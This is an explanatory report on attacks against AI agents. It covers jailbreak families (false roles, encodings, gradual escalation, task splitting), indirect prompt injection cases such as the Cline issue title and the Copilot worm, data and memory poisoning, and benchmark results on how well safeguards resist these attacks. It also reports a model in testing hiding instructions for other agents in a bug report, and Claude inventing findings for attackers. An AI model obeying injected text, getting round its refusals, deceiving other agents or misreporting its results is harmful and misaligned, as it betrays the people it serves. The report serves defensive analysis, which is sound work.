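# Jailbreaks and data poisoning: attacks that change what an AI agent does without breaking into its systems

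## How an AI agent works and what a security perimeter protects

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can trigger actions such as sending mail or running code. Companies now connect agents to mailboxes, document stores and payment systems. If an agent reads text written by an attacker, that text can make it forward private mail or pay a false invoice. The attacker does not have to break into the company's servers, its network or anyone's account.

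A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. Data poisoning means planting content in a model's training data, or in data it later consults, to change its behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that agents pose a class of security problem that existing cybersecurity frameworks were not designed for, although it still recommends those frameworks for the infrastructure around an agent. Testing that claim requires some knowledge of how an agent turns text into action and what a firewall or a login check examines.

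### How a language model produces text

A language model predicts how a text continues. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a nursery rhyme. Given "Mary had a little", the model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and "lamb" gets a high one. The software picks one of the most likely words, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model actually works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. A 300-word answer takes several hundred of these steps.

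The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, which developers set by training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next word in text from websites, books and forums. Software compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely, repeating this for trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore adjust the weights again in a second stage, post-training, using demonstrations of good answers and people's preferences between answers. UT Austin's *How models are made*, a set of teaching slides, attributes the ability to follow instructions to this stage.

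A model also learns to refuse certain requests during post-training. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, considers this training necessary but insufficient for agents, because developers used single exchanges for it, whereas an agent works through long chains of actions. This may be less true now, because the Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers train agents specifically to prioritize security.

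### The context window

Ordinary use of a model doesn't change its weights, so anything it has to work with beyond its training must be in its context window, the single sequence of text it reads before producing its next output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory. The window can be very large. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives one million tokens for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, which *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, also from Anthropic, equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

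The person using an agent writes only some of this text, often a small part. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what OpenAI's programming agent Codex assembles before the user's first request. The window starts with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and a set of model-specific instructions. These are followed by a description of the folders the agent may write to and the commands it must ask permission to run, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder. The standing instructions that a developer or deploying company places before the conversation are commonly called the system prompt.

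Each message in the window carries a role, which signals how much weight its content should have. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier output). The role is only a label within the sequence, and how consistently the model follows the ranking depends on training.

Other text arrives by retrieval, which searches a document store or the web and places the results in the context window. Many document stores search by meaning. They convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers, and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's.

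A model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so agents that need continuity keep notes. In Anthropic's illustration, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes it down. When the user starts a new conversation on Thursday, the software inserts the note before the user's first message. In a long conversation, the model also summarizes what has been said so far when the context window is nearly full. The summary replaces the original text and may lose some detail.

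### From request to action

A language model only produces text, but other software can treat some of that text as a request to do something, such as send an email. Model output that software carries out as an action is called a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process. The developer supplies a list of tools, with a description of each and the details it requires. The model outputs the name of a tool and fills in those details. Software then performs the operation and returns the result to the context window, where the model reads it before producing its next output.

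The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls to answer one request. Codex adds each result to the end of the existing text, so a document added at the third step is still there at the fortieth, unless a summary has replaced it.

A company's own software usually runs the tools that access its databases and email, but Anthropic can run the web search tool on its own servers. In that case, the search results normally reach the model before the company's software receives anything.

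### A purchasing assistant

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent as a purchasing assistant. The agent reads suppliers' emails, searches the company's documents and keeps notes between sessions. It can send email, and it can pay invoices of up to $5,000 without a person's approval.

The company is imaginary, but software firms already sell most of these functions. Microsoft's *Procurement Agent overview (production-ready preview)* describes an agent that monitors vendors' emails, separates order confirmations from change requests, and identifies the fields that a vendor wants to change. A purchaser then decides whether to apply the changes. The agent also drafts follow-up emails, which a person has to send unless an administrator has turned on automatic sending. According to Microsoft's *Reinventing source-to-pay with agentic ERP*, the New Zealand farm supplier Farmlands Cooperative uses the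 agent to automate half of its purchase-order email. SAP's *Accounts Payable Assistant* includes an agent that takes payment requests from documents and emails and triggers the payments. The imaginary assistant has more freedom than Microsoft's product does by default, since it can send email and spend money unsupervised.

One cycle of its work might go like this:

1. An employee asks the assistant to deal with an invoice that a packaging supplier sent that morning. The software places this request in the context window, after the system prompt, the tool definitions and the notes from earlier sessions.
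2. The model outputs a tool call to search the mailbox. The software runs the search and adds the supplier's email to the window, along with the text of the attached invoice.
3. The model outputs a call to search the company's documents. The software adds the matching purchase order and a passage from the supplier's contract.
4. The figures agree, and the total is $3,200. The model outputs a payment call containing the payee, the bank account and the amount. The payment system confirms that the sum is below the limit and transfers the money.
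5. The model outputs two more calls, one to email the supplier and one to save a note that this supplier bills monthly. It then produces a message telling the employee that the invoice is paid, and the cycle ends.

By step 4, the window holds text from the software's developer, the company, the employee and the supplier, all in one sequence. The table lists where text from outside the assistant's own software can reach the model.

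| Point of entry | Who can supply the text | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Any employee who may use the assistant, including text pasted from elsewhere | Immediately |
| Emails and attachments | Suppliers, and anyone else whose mail reaches the inbox | When the assistant opens the message |
| Company documents | Employees, and suppliers whose contracts, catalogues and forms the company has filed | When a search returns the passage |
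| Results from other tools | Whoever filled in the supplier record or the payment reference | When the tool returns its result |
| Tool descriptions | The provider of each connected tool | At the start of a session, or when the provider changes them |
| Saved notes and summaries | The assistant itself, drawing on any of the sources above | Later in the same session, or in later sessions |
| Training data | Authors of the web pages and other texts that the model's developer collected, and correspondents whose emails the company uses for further training | During training, with effects in any later session |

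An agent that searches the web would add every public page to the list.

Chu writes that agents typically have to give the most authority to the developer, followed by the operator (here the manufacturer), the user, and finally the environment, which covers everything the agent encounters while it works. Suppliers' emails and most retrieved documents belong to the environment. Chu adds that tool results usually enter the context window without any explicit label showing how far to trust them.

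### What the conventional controls inspect

Perimeter security consists of controls, such as firewalls and passwords, that restrict who and what may enter a network or account. The manufacturer would normally combine these with permissions inside its systems, encryption and malware scanning.

A firewall controls traffic between networks, or between individual machines, that have different levels of protection. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes several types, which differ in how much of the traffic they examine. Data crosses a network in small units called packets. The simplest firewall, the packet filter, checks where each packet comes from, where it is going, which protocol it uses and in which direction it is travelling, but ignores its content. Stateful inspection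 adds a record of open connections, so that the firewall can reject a packet that is presented as part of an existing connection but matches none on record.

Application firewalls inspect traffic more deeply. They can detect a forbidden type of email attachment, such as an executable program, or a sequence of commands that does not fit the protocol. They can also check the form of an input. Scarfone and Hoffman give the example of a username 1,000 characters long, which is suspicious for its length alone. Application-proxy gateways stand between the two machines so that neither connects directly to the other, and some can decrypt the traffic, examine it and encrypt it again. Each of these firewalls either lets traffic through or blocks it, and the guide's general advice is to block whatever the company's policy does not expressly permit. The manufacturer's policy has to permit incoming email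 because suppliers send their invoices that way.

Passwords and other login checks deal with identity. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), authentication shows that whoever is logging in is the account's established holder, by verifying that they control an authenticator tied to the account, such as a password or a physical security key. If the check succeeds, a session opens under that identity. The purchasing assistant also has to pass such checks, typically by presenting a stored digital key to the mail server and the payment system, which then treat its requests as coming from its account.

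Once the session is open, access permissions determine what the account can do. NIST defines access control as the decision to permit or deny a subject access to system objects such as data, applications and services. The system checks which account is making the request, which object the request is for and what action is requested. The assistant's account may read the purchasing mailbox but perhaps not the personnel files, and it may pay $3,200 but not $32,000. Under the principle of least privilege, a program has only the permissions its current task requires.

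Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, whether the data is crossing a network or stored on a disk. The protocols that protect web traffic also let the receiving computer verify which server it has reached and detect any alteration on the way. An encrypted connection between the supplier's mail server and the manufacturer's therefore keeps outsiders from reading or changing the invoice in transit. It delivers the invoice as the supplier wrote it, without evaluating the content.

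Malware scanners check files and programs for harmful code. They compare each file with the signatures of known malware, and many also look for suspicious structure or run the file in an isolated environment to observe its behaviour. The scanner then delivers, quarantines or deletes the file. In a PDF invoice, it would look for a hidden program or for data built to exploit a flaw in the software that opens the file.

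## Manipulating behaviour and breaching infrastructure: where the line runs

A thief who wants $3,200 from the manufacturer could steal the digital key that the purchasing assistant presents to the payment system and order a transfer directly, without involving the language model. The thief could also email an invoice containing text that leads the model to pay the wrong account. The payment system would then receive a request with a valid key, from the right account, for a sum below the limit. The manufacturer loses the same amount either way, but replacing the key would stop only the first kind of theft.

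Two questions distinguish these attacks: whether the attacker gained unauthorized access, and whether the model chose the harmful action because of content the attacker supplied.

### What the two questions cover

Access counts as granted when someone entitled to give it has done so, even carelessly. Anyone may write to the purchasing address, so a stranger who emails it gains no new access, but a stranger who reads the inbox with a stolen password gains access that was never granted.

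The influence question concerns only decisions that the system's designers left to the model, such as whether an invoice looks genuine or whether a request breaks a rule. Without that limit, anyone who types a request would count as influencing the model, because every tool call follows from somebody's request. If the designers let the model grant a request to anyone who makes it, the model is just passing the request along. A false statement that a supplier has changed banks can be enough to influence a decision, even if the attacker's content includes no instruction.

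There also has to be an attacker. The software developer Simon Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. While summarizing its own work, a model in training added instructions telling itself that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots. OpenAI saw no change in its behaviour afterwards, and a later summary left the instructions out. Willison files this under prompt injection, and the instructions did enter the context window the same way. But no outsider supplied them, so this was a model fault rather than an attack.

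The two questions give four combinations, shown here with the purchasing assistant.

| | No new access | Access that nobody had granted |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's choice not influenced** | Permission failure: the assistant can send price lists to anyone who asks, and a competitor asks | Breach: a thief steals the assistant's key and orders a payment |
| **Model's choice influenced** | Manipulation: a supplier's email leads the assistant to pay the wrong account | Both: an intruder uses a stolen password to alter a stored contract, and the assistant pays on the altered terms |

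People easily mistake a permission failure for manipulation, because in both cases an outsider sends text to a model and harm follows. To protect the price lists, the manufacturer would have to restrict who can receive them, since making the model more resistant to manipulation would not help.

### Who supplies the text, when it enters and what it changes

Manipulative attacks differ among themselves in three respects.

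| Attack | Who supplies the text | When it enters | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | During use | What the model is willing to do, usually for one conversation |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party whose content the agent reads | During use | The task the agent is carrying out |
| Poisoned document | Anyone who can add to or edit a collection that the agent searches | In storage | Answers and actions whenever a search returns the document |
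| Memory poisoning | A third party or another user, by way of the agent's notes | In storage | Later sessions |
| Poisoned training data | Anyone whose text the developer collects | In training | The model's weights, and so every copy of the model |

Data poisoning covers the last three rows. Poisoned training data can also leave a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

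The source of the text determines whether the user is the attacker or a victim. The manufacturer can suspend the account of an employee who jailbreaks the purchasing assistant, but it has no such control over someone who writes a web page. The source can also be another AI model. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in July 2026, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. One of its methods, Willison recounts, was to hide instructions for other coding agents in a bug report.

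How long an attack lasts depends partly on when the model takes in the attacker's text. Text in an email usually stops affecting the agent when the session ends, unless the agent has saved a note based on it. A poisoned document keeps working until somebody finds and removes it. Deleting a poisoned web page does not fix a model that has already been trained on it, because the effect is in the weights.

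A jailbreak interferes with the model's rules, and an injected instruction interferes with its task. A stored contract with a false price may affect neither. The assistant then pays too much even though it stays within its rules and does exactly what the employee asked.

A single attack can move from one row to another. Willison describes a worm, content that spreads by copying itself, that Håkon Måløy built to target Microsoft's Copilot in Word. Måløy hid instructions in a document that somebody might later use as a source. Copilot could follow the instructions while drafting a new document and also copy them into it, making the new document a carrier too. The instructions enter while Copilot is in use and end up in a stored document.

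### The NIST and OWASP taxonomies

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025), by Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce and colleagues, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, training or deployment, and by the attacker's goals and capabilities. For generative models, the goals are to make the system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information, or obtain output that the developer meant to prevent. The capabilities include control over training data, the ability to query the model, and control over a resource that the model reads while in use, such as a web page.

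The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, writes for developers who want to know what to fix. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* ranks prompt injection first and data and model poisoning fourth. It also lists "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. The price-list example belongs in this category. NIST's taxonomy has no close equivalent because it classifies attacks rather than design mistakes.

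OWASP and NIST disagree about whether a jailbreak is a prompt injection. OWASP defines jailbreaking as the form of prompt injection in which the input makes the model disregard its safety rules entirely. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's position. It counts jailbreaks among direct prompting attacks, which come from the system's main user, and reserves "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that come through a resource the model reads. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, distinguishes prompt injection, which attacks an application built on top of a model, from jailbreaking, which targets the rules trained into the model itself.

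A technical argument for using one term is that both attacks rely on the model giving some text more authority than it should have. Willison reports work by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that links both problems to a weakness they call role confusion, in which models judge where a passage comes from partly by its style. An attacker can also combine the two by planting text in a web page that gets an agent to do something it would refuse to do for a user.

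The separation is more useful, however, to anyone who runs an agent. A jailbreak usually asks for something that the developer has decided nobody should get, so training the model to refuse such requests is at least a relevant defence. An injected instruction may ask for something the assistant does every day, such as forwarding an email. The request is harmful only because of who wanted the email sent, so a model trained to recognize dangerous subjects would not detect it.

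NIST and OWASP also use "data poisoning" differently. NIST uses the term only for training data. OWASP's entry also covers the embeddings that many document stores search, and its separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* has an entry for memory and context poisoning. In NIST's terms, someone who plants a false contract in the manufacturer's document store is controlling a resource, not poisoning data.

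The wider sense of "poisoning" is useful for grouping attacks whose effects persist, but it can mislead anyone comparing results. Controlling one document among thousands in a company's store is very different from controlling one page among the billions that a developer collects. Recovery differs too, since an administrator can delete a document from the store in seconds. A success rate for "poisoning" therefore means little unless the reader knows which data the attacker controlled.

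### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, using one of the company's own AI tools along the way. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, an accusation North Korea denies. Binance's first statement, its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, did not mention AI. It described how the attacker used an engineer's compromised laptop to reach a program on Binance's servers and submit unauthorized withdrawals. A fuller report on 3 November mentioned the AI tool. Reuters summarized that report in a story published by The Korea Times as *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), and Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026) quotes from it at length.

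The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search ad and downloaded a doctored copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the hackers knew who worked on the wallets. In September they interviewed a second engineer for a fake job and set an assignment that installed malware on the engineer's work computer. The malware evaded the computer's security software.

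On 20 October the attackers used this computer, together with the internal AI tool, to take control of two wallet engineers' computers. One was the engineer from June, whose computer held a token, a stored credential that let its holder deploy software on Binance's servers. On 29 October they logged on to the other engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy their own program, and started the withdrawals. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets in four minutes. Transfers of other currencies went on for almost four hours.

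The answer to the access question is yes, several times over. The influence question is open for one step, because neither account explains what the attackers did with the AI tool on 20 October. They may have used functions that the second engineer was entitled to use, exploited a flaw in the tool's software, or used prompts to get the model to break its rules. Only the last would be manipulation, and nobody has reported it. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques, and Muncaster reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This suggests a problem of access but doesn't prove it.

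Even so, Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI ..." Segal says the other steps needed no AI model: the doctored software, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software.

Segal has a good point. An internal agent that can reach colleagues' computers is useful to anyone who takes over one employee's machine, and the intruder may not have to manipulate anything. A company that thinks only about hostile text could overlook this. Segal also calls the theft the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. The claim depends on the word "large", since the Meta and Cline cases had both raised the question earlier in the year,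 with far smaller losses.

Specialists proposed conventional remedies. Segal recommends running unvetted code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that firms need to control what employees can download and run on company laptops, and what permissions each user has. Either measure might have stopped the attack in September, weeks before it involved the AI tool.

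### Meta's support assistant

At the start of June 2026, news spread that hackers had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for access. Willison describes a video in which a hacker gives the assistant the target's username and asks it to link the account to a new email address. He had trouble believing the story until several sources confirmed it. Meta had connected the assistant to its support system in a way that let it skip the whole account recovery process.

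The literal answer to the influence question is yes. The hackers lied in their request about who owned the account, and the assistant acted on it. But there is no sign that Meta had left the model to judge ownership, or that the hackers had to argue with it. Going by the reports, a model that followed its instructions perfectly would have done the same. Willison concludes that the case hardly qualifies as prompt injection.

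It was an authorization failure because the assistant could reassign accounts and no other part of the system checked whether the person asking had a right to the account. Ordinary software could make that check, for example by sending a code to the email address already on file and refusing the change until the user enters it. The classification would be different if Meta had instructed the assistant to verify ownership and the hackers had prompted it to skip that step. Even then, the software check would have been the better protection, since it works regardless of what the hacker tells the assistant.

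Anyone may talk to a support assistant, so the hackers needed no special access to make the request. But once the assistant granted it, they were inside other people's accounts.

### A forged click and a booby-trapped archive

Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that can act on the user's behalf. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw in it that the firm Manifold Security published in July. The extension runs one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check whether the click was real. Any other extension in the same browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, and critical for users who had let Claude act without asking, because Claude would then read the data silently.

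The answer to the influence question is no, because the attacker writes nothing for the model to read and Claude carries out one of its own standard tasks as designed. The answer to the access question is yes, because the user installed the other extension but never allowed it to open their mail. This is a familiar type of software flaw, and the fix is to verify where the click came from. Constantin presents this attack and three others from the same ten days as four instances of a single flaw. They share a cause, in that each agent had wide powers over private data, but verifying clicks would not help with the one that involved poisoned memory.

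An attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is harder to classify. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August that it worked 80% of the time, even with a second model reviewing each action. In Willison's summary, the agent downloads and unpacks an archive, then runs apparently harmless code, which loads a malicious file from the archive without the model detecting it. Willison first called this prompt injection, but a reader objected that the model never follows any instruction from the attacker's website. Three days later Willison agreed and renamed it a "confused environment" attack.

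The reader was right about the label, but the answer to the influence question is still yes. The attacker's content led the model to choose a harmful action, even though the model did not recognise it as harmful. A definition that requires the model to obey a planted instruction would exclude this attack, and a defence that looks only for planted instructions would miss it.

### Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developers used another agent, Claude Code, to sort incoming bug reports. In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorized version of Cline after an attack that began with the title of a bug report. Adnan Khan, whose analysis Willison retells, had found the weakness and warned the developers, but they did not act in time.

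Claude Code ran every time anyone opened an issue (a bug report) on the code-hosting site GitHub, and it had permission to execute commands. The software placed the issue's title in the model's instructions. An attacker could therefore write a title that led the model to install the attacker's own package, which would run its code during installation.

This alone would have achieved little, because the sorting process had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the process that built Cline's nightly releases. The attacker's code could replace files in that cache. When the release process loaded the replacements, they ran with access to the publishing credentials and stole them.

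The answer to both questions is yes for the Cline attack as a whole. That puts it in the same cell of the table as the intruder who uses a stolen password to alter a contract, although the intruder's breach made the manipulation possible, while in the Cline attack manipulation made the breach possible. The distinction between manipulation and breach works better for classifying the steps of an attack than for classifying whole attacks.

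| Step | Did the attacker gain new access? | Did the attacker's content influence the model's choice? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker opens an issue | No, anyone may open one | Not yet |
| The agent reads the title and installs the package | Yes, the attacker's code now runs on Cline's automated system | Yes |
| The package replaces files in the shared cache | Yes | No |
| The release process loads the files, which steal the publishing credentials | Yes | No |
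| The attacker publishes a new version of Cline | Yes, with the stolen credentials | No |

After the model made one bad choice, the rest of the attack was a conventional intrusion. Cline's users were lucky that the unauthorized version did nothing more dangerous than install OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant.

The developers could have protected themselves by not letting the agent execute commands, or by giving the release process its own cache. A separate cache is routine practice unrelated to AI, and it would have closed this route to the credentials even if the attacker fully controlled the agent. An incident report that classified the case as "prompt injection" would direct attention to the issue title and the model's response to it, and away from the cache.

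## Jailbreaks: getting a model to set aside its own rules

Most people who attempt a jailbreak are authorized users of the ordinary interface. For example, an employee who wants the purchasing assistant to forge an invoice can log in with their own password and ask. If the model refuses, the employee can try other ways of asking to get it to comply.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attempt as a modified version of a prompt the model was trained to refuse, written to get an answer to the original prompt. The attacker may revise the modified prompt after each reply, but cannot see the model's weights, change the system prompt or edit earlier messages. The attempt succeeds if the reply is on topic, even if it is inaccurate. Answering a question about bombs with instructions for a bath bomb does not count.

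A model that answers a forbidden request when asked directly has not been jailbroken. The developer's training left a gap, and the user didn't have to get around anything.

### Why refusals fail

Wei and colleagues propose two reasons why jailbreaks work, and the first is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can word a request so that refusing would mean disobeying an apparently harmless instruction or producing text that pre-training made very unlikely. Because each token affects those that follow, a reply that begins cooperatively tends to stay cooperative.

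The second cause is mismatched generalization. Pre-training uses a much larger and more varied set of text than safety training does, so the model can understand some requests in forms it was not trained to refuse.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues used them to design new attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They tried the attacks on 32 requests from the developers' own safety testing, and the best attacks on 317 more requests that they had not looked at during the design. The attacks succeeded on all 32 and on more than 96% of the requests overall. When the researchers reversed the instructions in one attack on GPT-4, the model no longer produced forbidden material for any request. This suggests that the content of the instructions mattered, and not just their strangeness.

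Those models are long out of date, but the explanation is still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) relies on the same two causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as a prominent hypothesis and states that the reasons for failure are insufficiently understood. That caution seems fair, because the 2023 experiments showed that the two ideas help predict which attacks work but did not show what happens inside the model when an attack succeeds.

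Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem, and later evidence supports them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack. Differences in test scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

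Jailbreaks come in several families, and an attacker can combine them:

- A false role gives the request a respectable purpose, such as research or testing.
- An unusual encoding puts the request in a form that the model can read but that its safety training barely covered.
- Gradual escalation starts with innocent requests and approaches the forbidden one over many turns.
- Splitting divides a forbidden task into parts that look harmless separately.

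False roles work mainly through competing objectives, and encodings work mainly through mismatched generalization. Escalation may involve both. Splitting a task into parts doesn't fit either cause well, because the model may have no good reason to refuse any of the parts. More refusal training is of limited use when the model never sees the whole task.

### When the model can act

A jailbroken agent can carry out a harmful task itself, while a jailbroken chatbot produces text that somebody still has to use. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for this kind of agent misuse. It contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, expanded to 440 by varying the detail and adding hints. In one task, the agent must find a forger and order a fake passport.

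Each task requires two to eight simulated tools, so the agent sends no real email and moves no real money. The harm score measures how much of the task the agent completes, using checks such as whether it called the right tools in the right order. A separate model judges whether the agent refused. Each task also has a harmless counterpart, which shows how competent the agent is when it has no reason to refuse.

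The researchers first made each request plainly. They then added one jailbreak template, written for chatbots and slightly adapted for tool use, and tried it once per task.

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, plain request | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 85.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 56.1% | 78.5% | 3.5% |
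| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 48.9% | 13.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 rarely refused the harmful requests, and GPT-4o refused only about half of them. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that safety training for conversation does not fully carry over to agents. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tests this more directly by giving harmful requests, with and without tools, to 11 models that handle both images and text. It found that the models refused less reliably when they used tools.

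The jailbreak also left the agents' skills intact. On the tasks it did not refuse, a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on the harmless versions. Some chatbot jailbreaks, by contrast, make a model noticeably less capable. However, the tasks were fairly easy, and the imitation tools made them even easier. The user also sent only one message, so the benchmark could not measure the effect of follow-up messages.

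*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) used AgentHarm's tasks to study longer conversations. Its system, STING, uses one model to invent an innocent-looking persona and divide the task into steps. A second model plays the persona. Two more check whether the target has refused or completed the current step, so the attacking model can try again or move on. The researchers ran 44 scenarios in four wordings each, with up to ten plans per wording and ten turns per plan.

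| Model | Harm score, one plain request | Harm score, STING |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 |

This comparison favours STING, because its score is the best result from up to ten plans, while the plain request was tried only once. But the extra attempts don't explain the whole difference. An older multi-turn method designed for chatbots had up to five plans per request and still did worse than the plain request on all five models.

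Talokar and colleagues also ran the attack in six languages other than English. Earlier chatbot studies had found that models refused less reliably in languages with little training data, as mismatched generalization would predict. In this study the effect was inconsistent, and Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Telugu than in English. The agents performed harmless tasks about equally well in every language, so weaker ability in some languages is unlikely to be masking a vulnerability. Developers may have closed the gap between languages, or it may matter less when an agent works through tools.

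### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

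The operators used a false role, telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing clients' defences. They also used splitting, with software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave these to separate instances of Claude without the context that would have revealed their purpose. Checking whether a password works, for instance, is routine in an authorized security test. Chu describes the general problem as harm that arises from a combination of authorized actions rather than any single one.

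People chose the targets. Claude mapped each network, catalogued the services running on it, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once an operator had approved the attack, Claude used the code to get in. It collected login credentials from internal systems and worked out what each one gave access to. At one technology company, it searched databases, extracted information and sorted it by intelligence value. It also documented its work, which let another operator take over or resume the attack later.

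Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs.

Anthropic eventually detected the group through its volume of activity, not because Claude refused a request. At the peak, Claude was handling several operations per second. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks.

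Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as new discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The operators also decided when to move from scanning to attack, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. Anthropic's description of the attack as "largely executed without human intervention" therefore describes who did the work more accurately than who made the decisions.

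The report names no victims and gives no network addresses or file signatures that other companies could look for in their records. Security researchers criticised these omissions when the report came out, and some doubted that Claude had been so autonomous. Their doubts have some force, because Anthropic treats the speed of the requests as proof of autonomy, but ordinary scripts can also send several requests per second, and the group had written software to coordinate the work. The report also doesn't explain how Anthropic arrived at its figure of 80 to 90%. These doubts concern how much Claude did, not whether the operators persuaded it to take part.

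### Classifiers and the effort a jailbreak takes

Training a model to refuse relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. Developers have therefore added classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs and can block a reply even if the main model has complied.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the reply with a list of prohibited kinds of help and blocks the most dangerous replies. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. If these suggest harmful content, OpenAI pauses the reply for a further check. It may also review repeatedly flagged accounts more closely, restrict them or ban them.

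Talokar and colleagues tested two general-purpose filters against STING, with Qwen3-Next as the target. In English, Meta's Prompt Guard reduced the harm score by 3.8% and OpenAI's moderation service by 12.5%. A short safety instruction in the system prompt did better, with an average reduction of 37.3% across seven languages, although it also lowered scores on harmless tasks by 5.8%. The effect of such instructions depends heavily on the model. In the AgentHarm tests, a similar instruction cut the jailbroken GPT-4o's harm score from 72.7% to 9.5% but left Mistral Large 2's almost unchanged.

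The UK AI Security Institute measures a system's resistance by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. By the end of 2025, it had found one for every system it had tested, and the answers it obtained were about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But jailbreaks were getting harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to obtain prohibited biological information rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. A publicly known method worked on the first model, but the second required a new one.

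This progress was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking took about 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads the institute's red team (its simulated attackers), attributes the gains to investment in safeguards, not to the models' greater intelligence. Models with openly published weights are much harder to protect, because anyone who downloads one can train the refusals out of it and switch off the classifiers.

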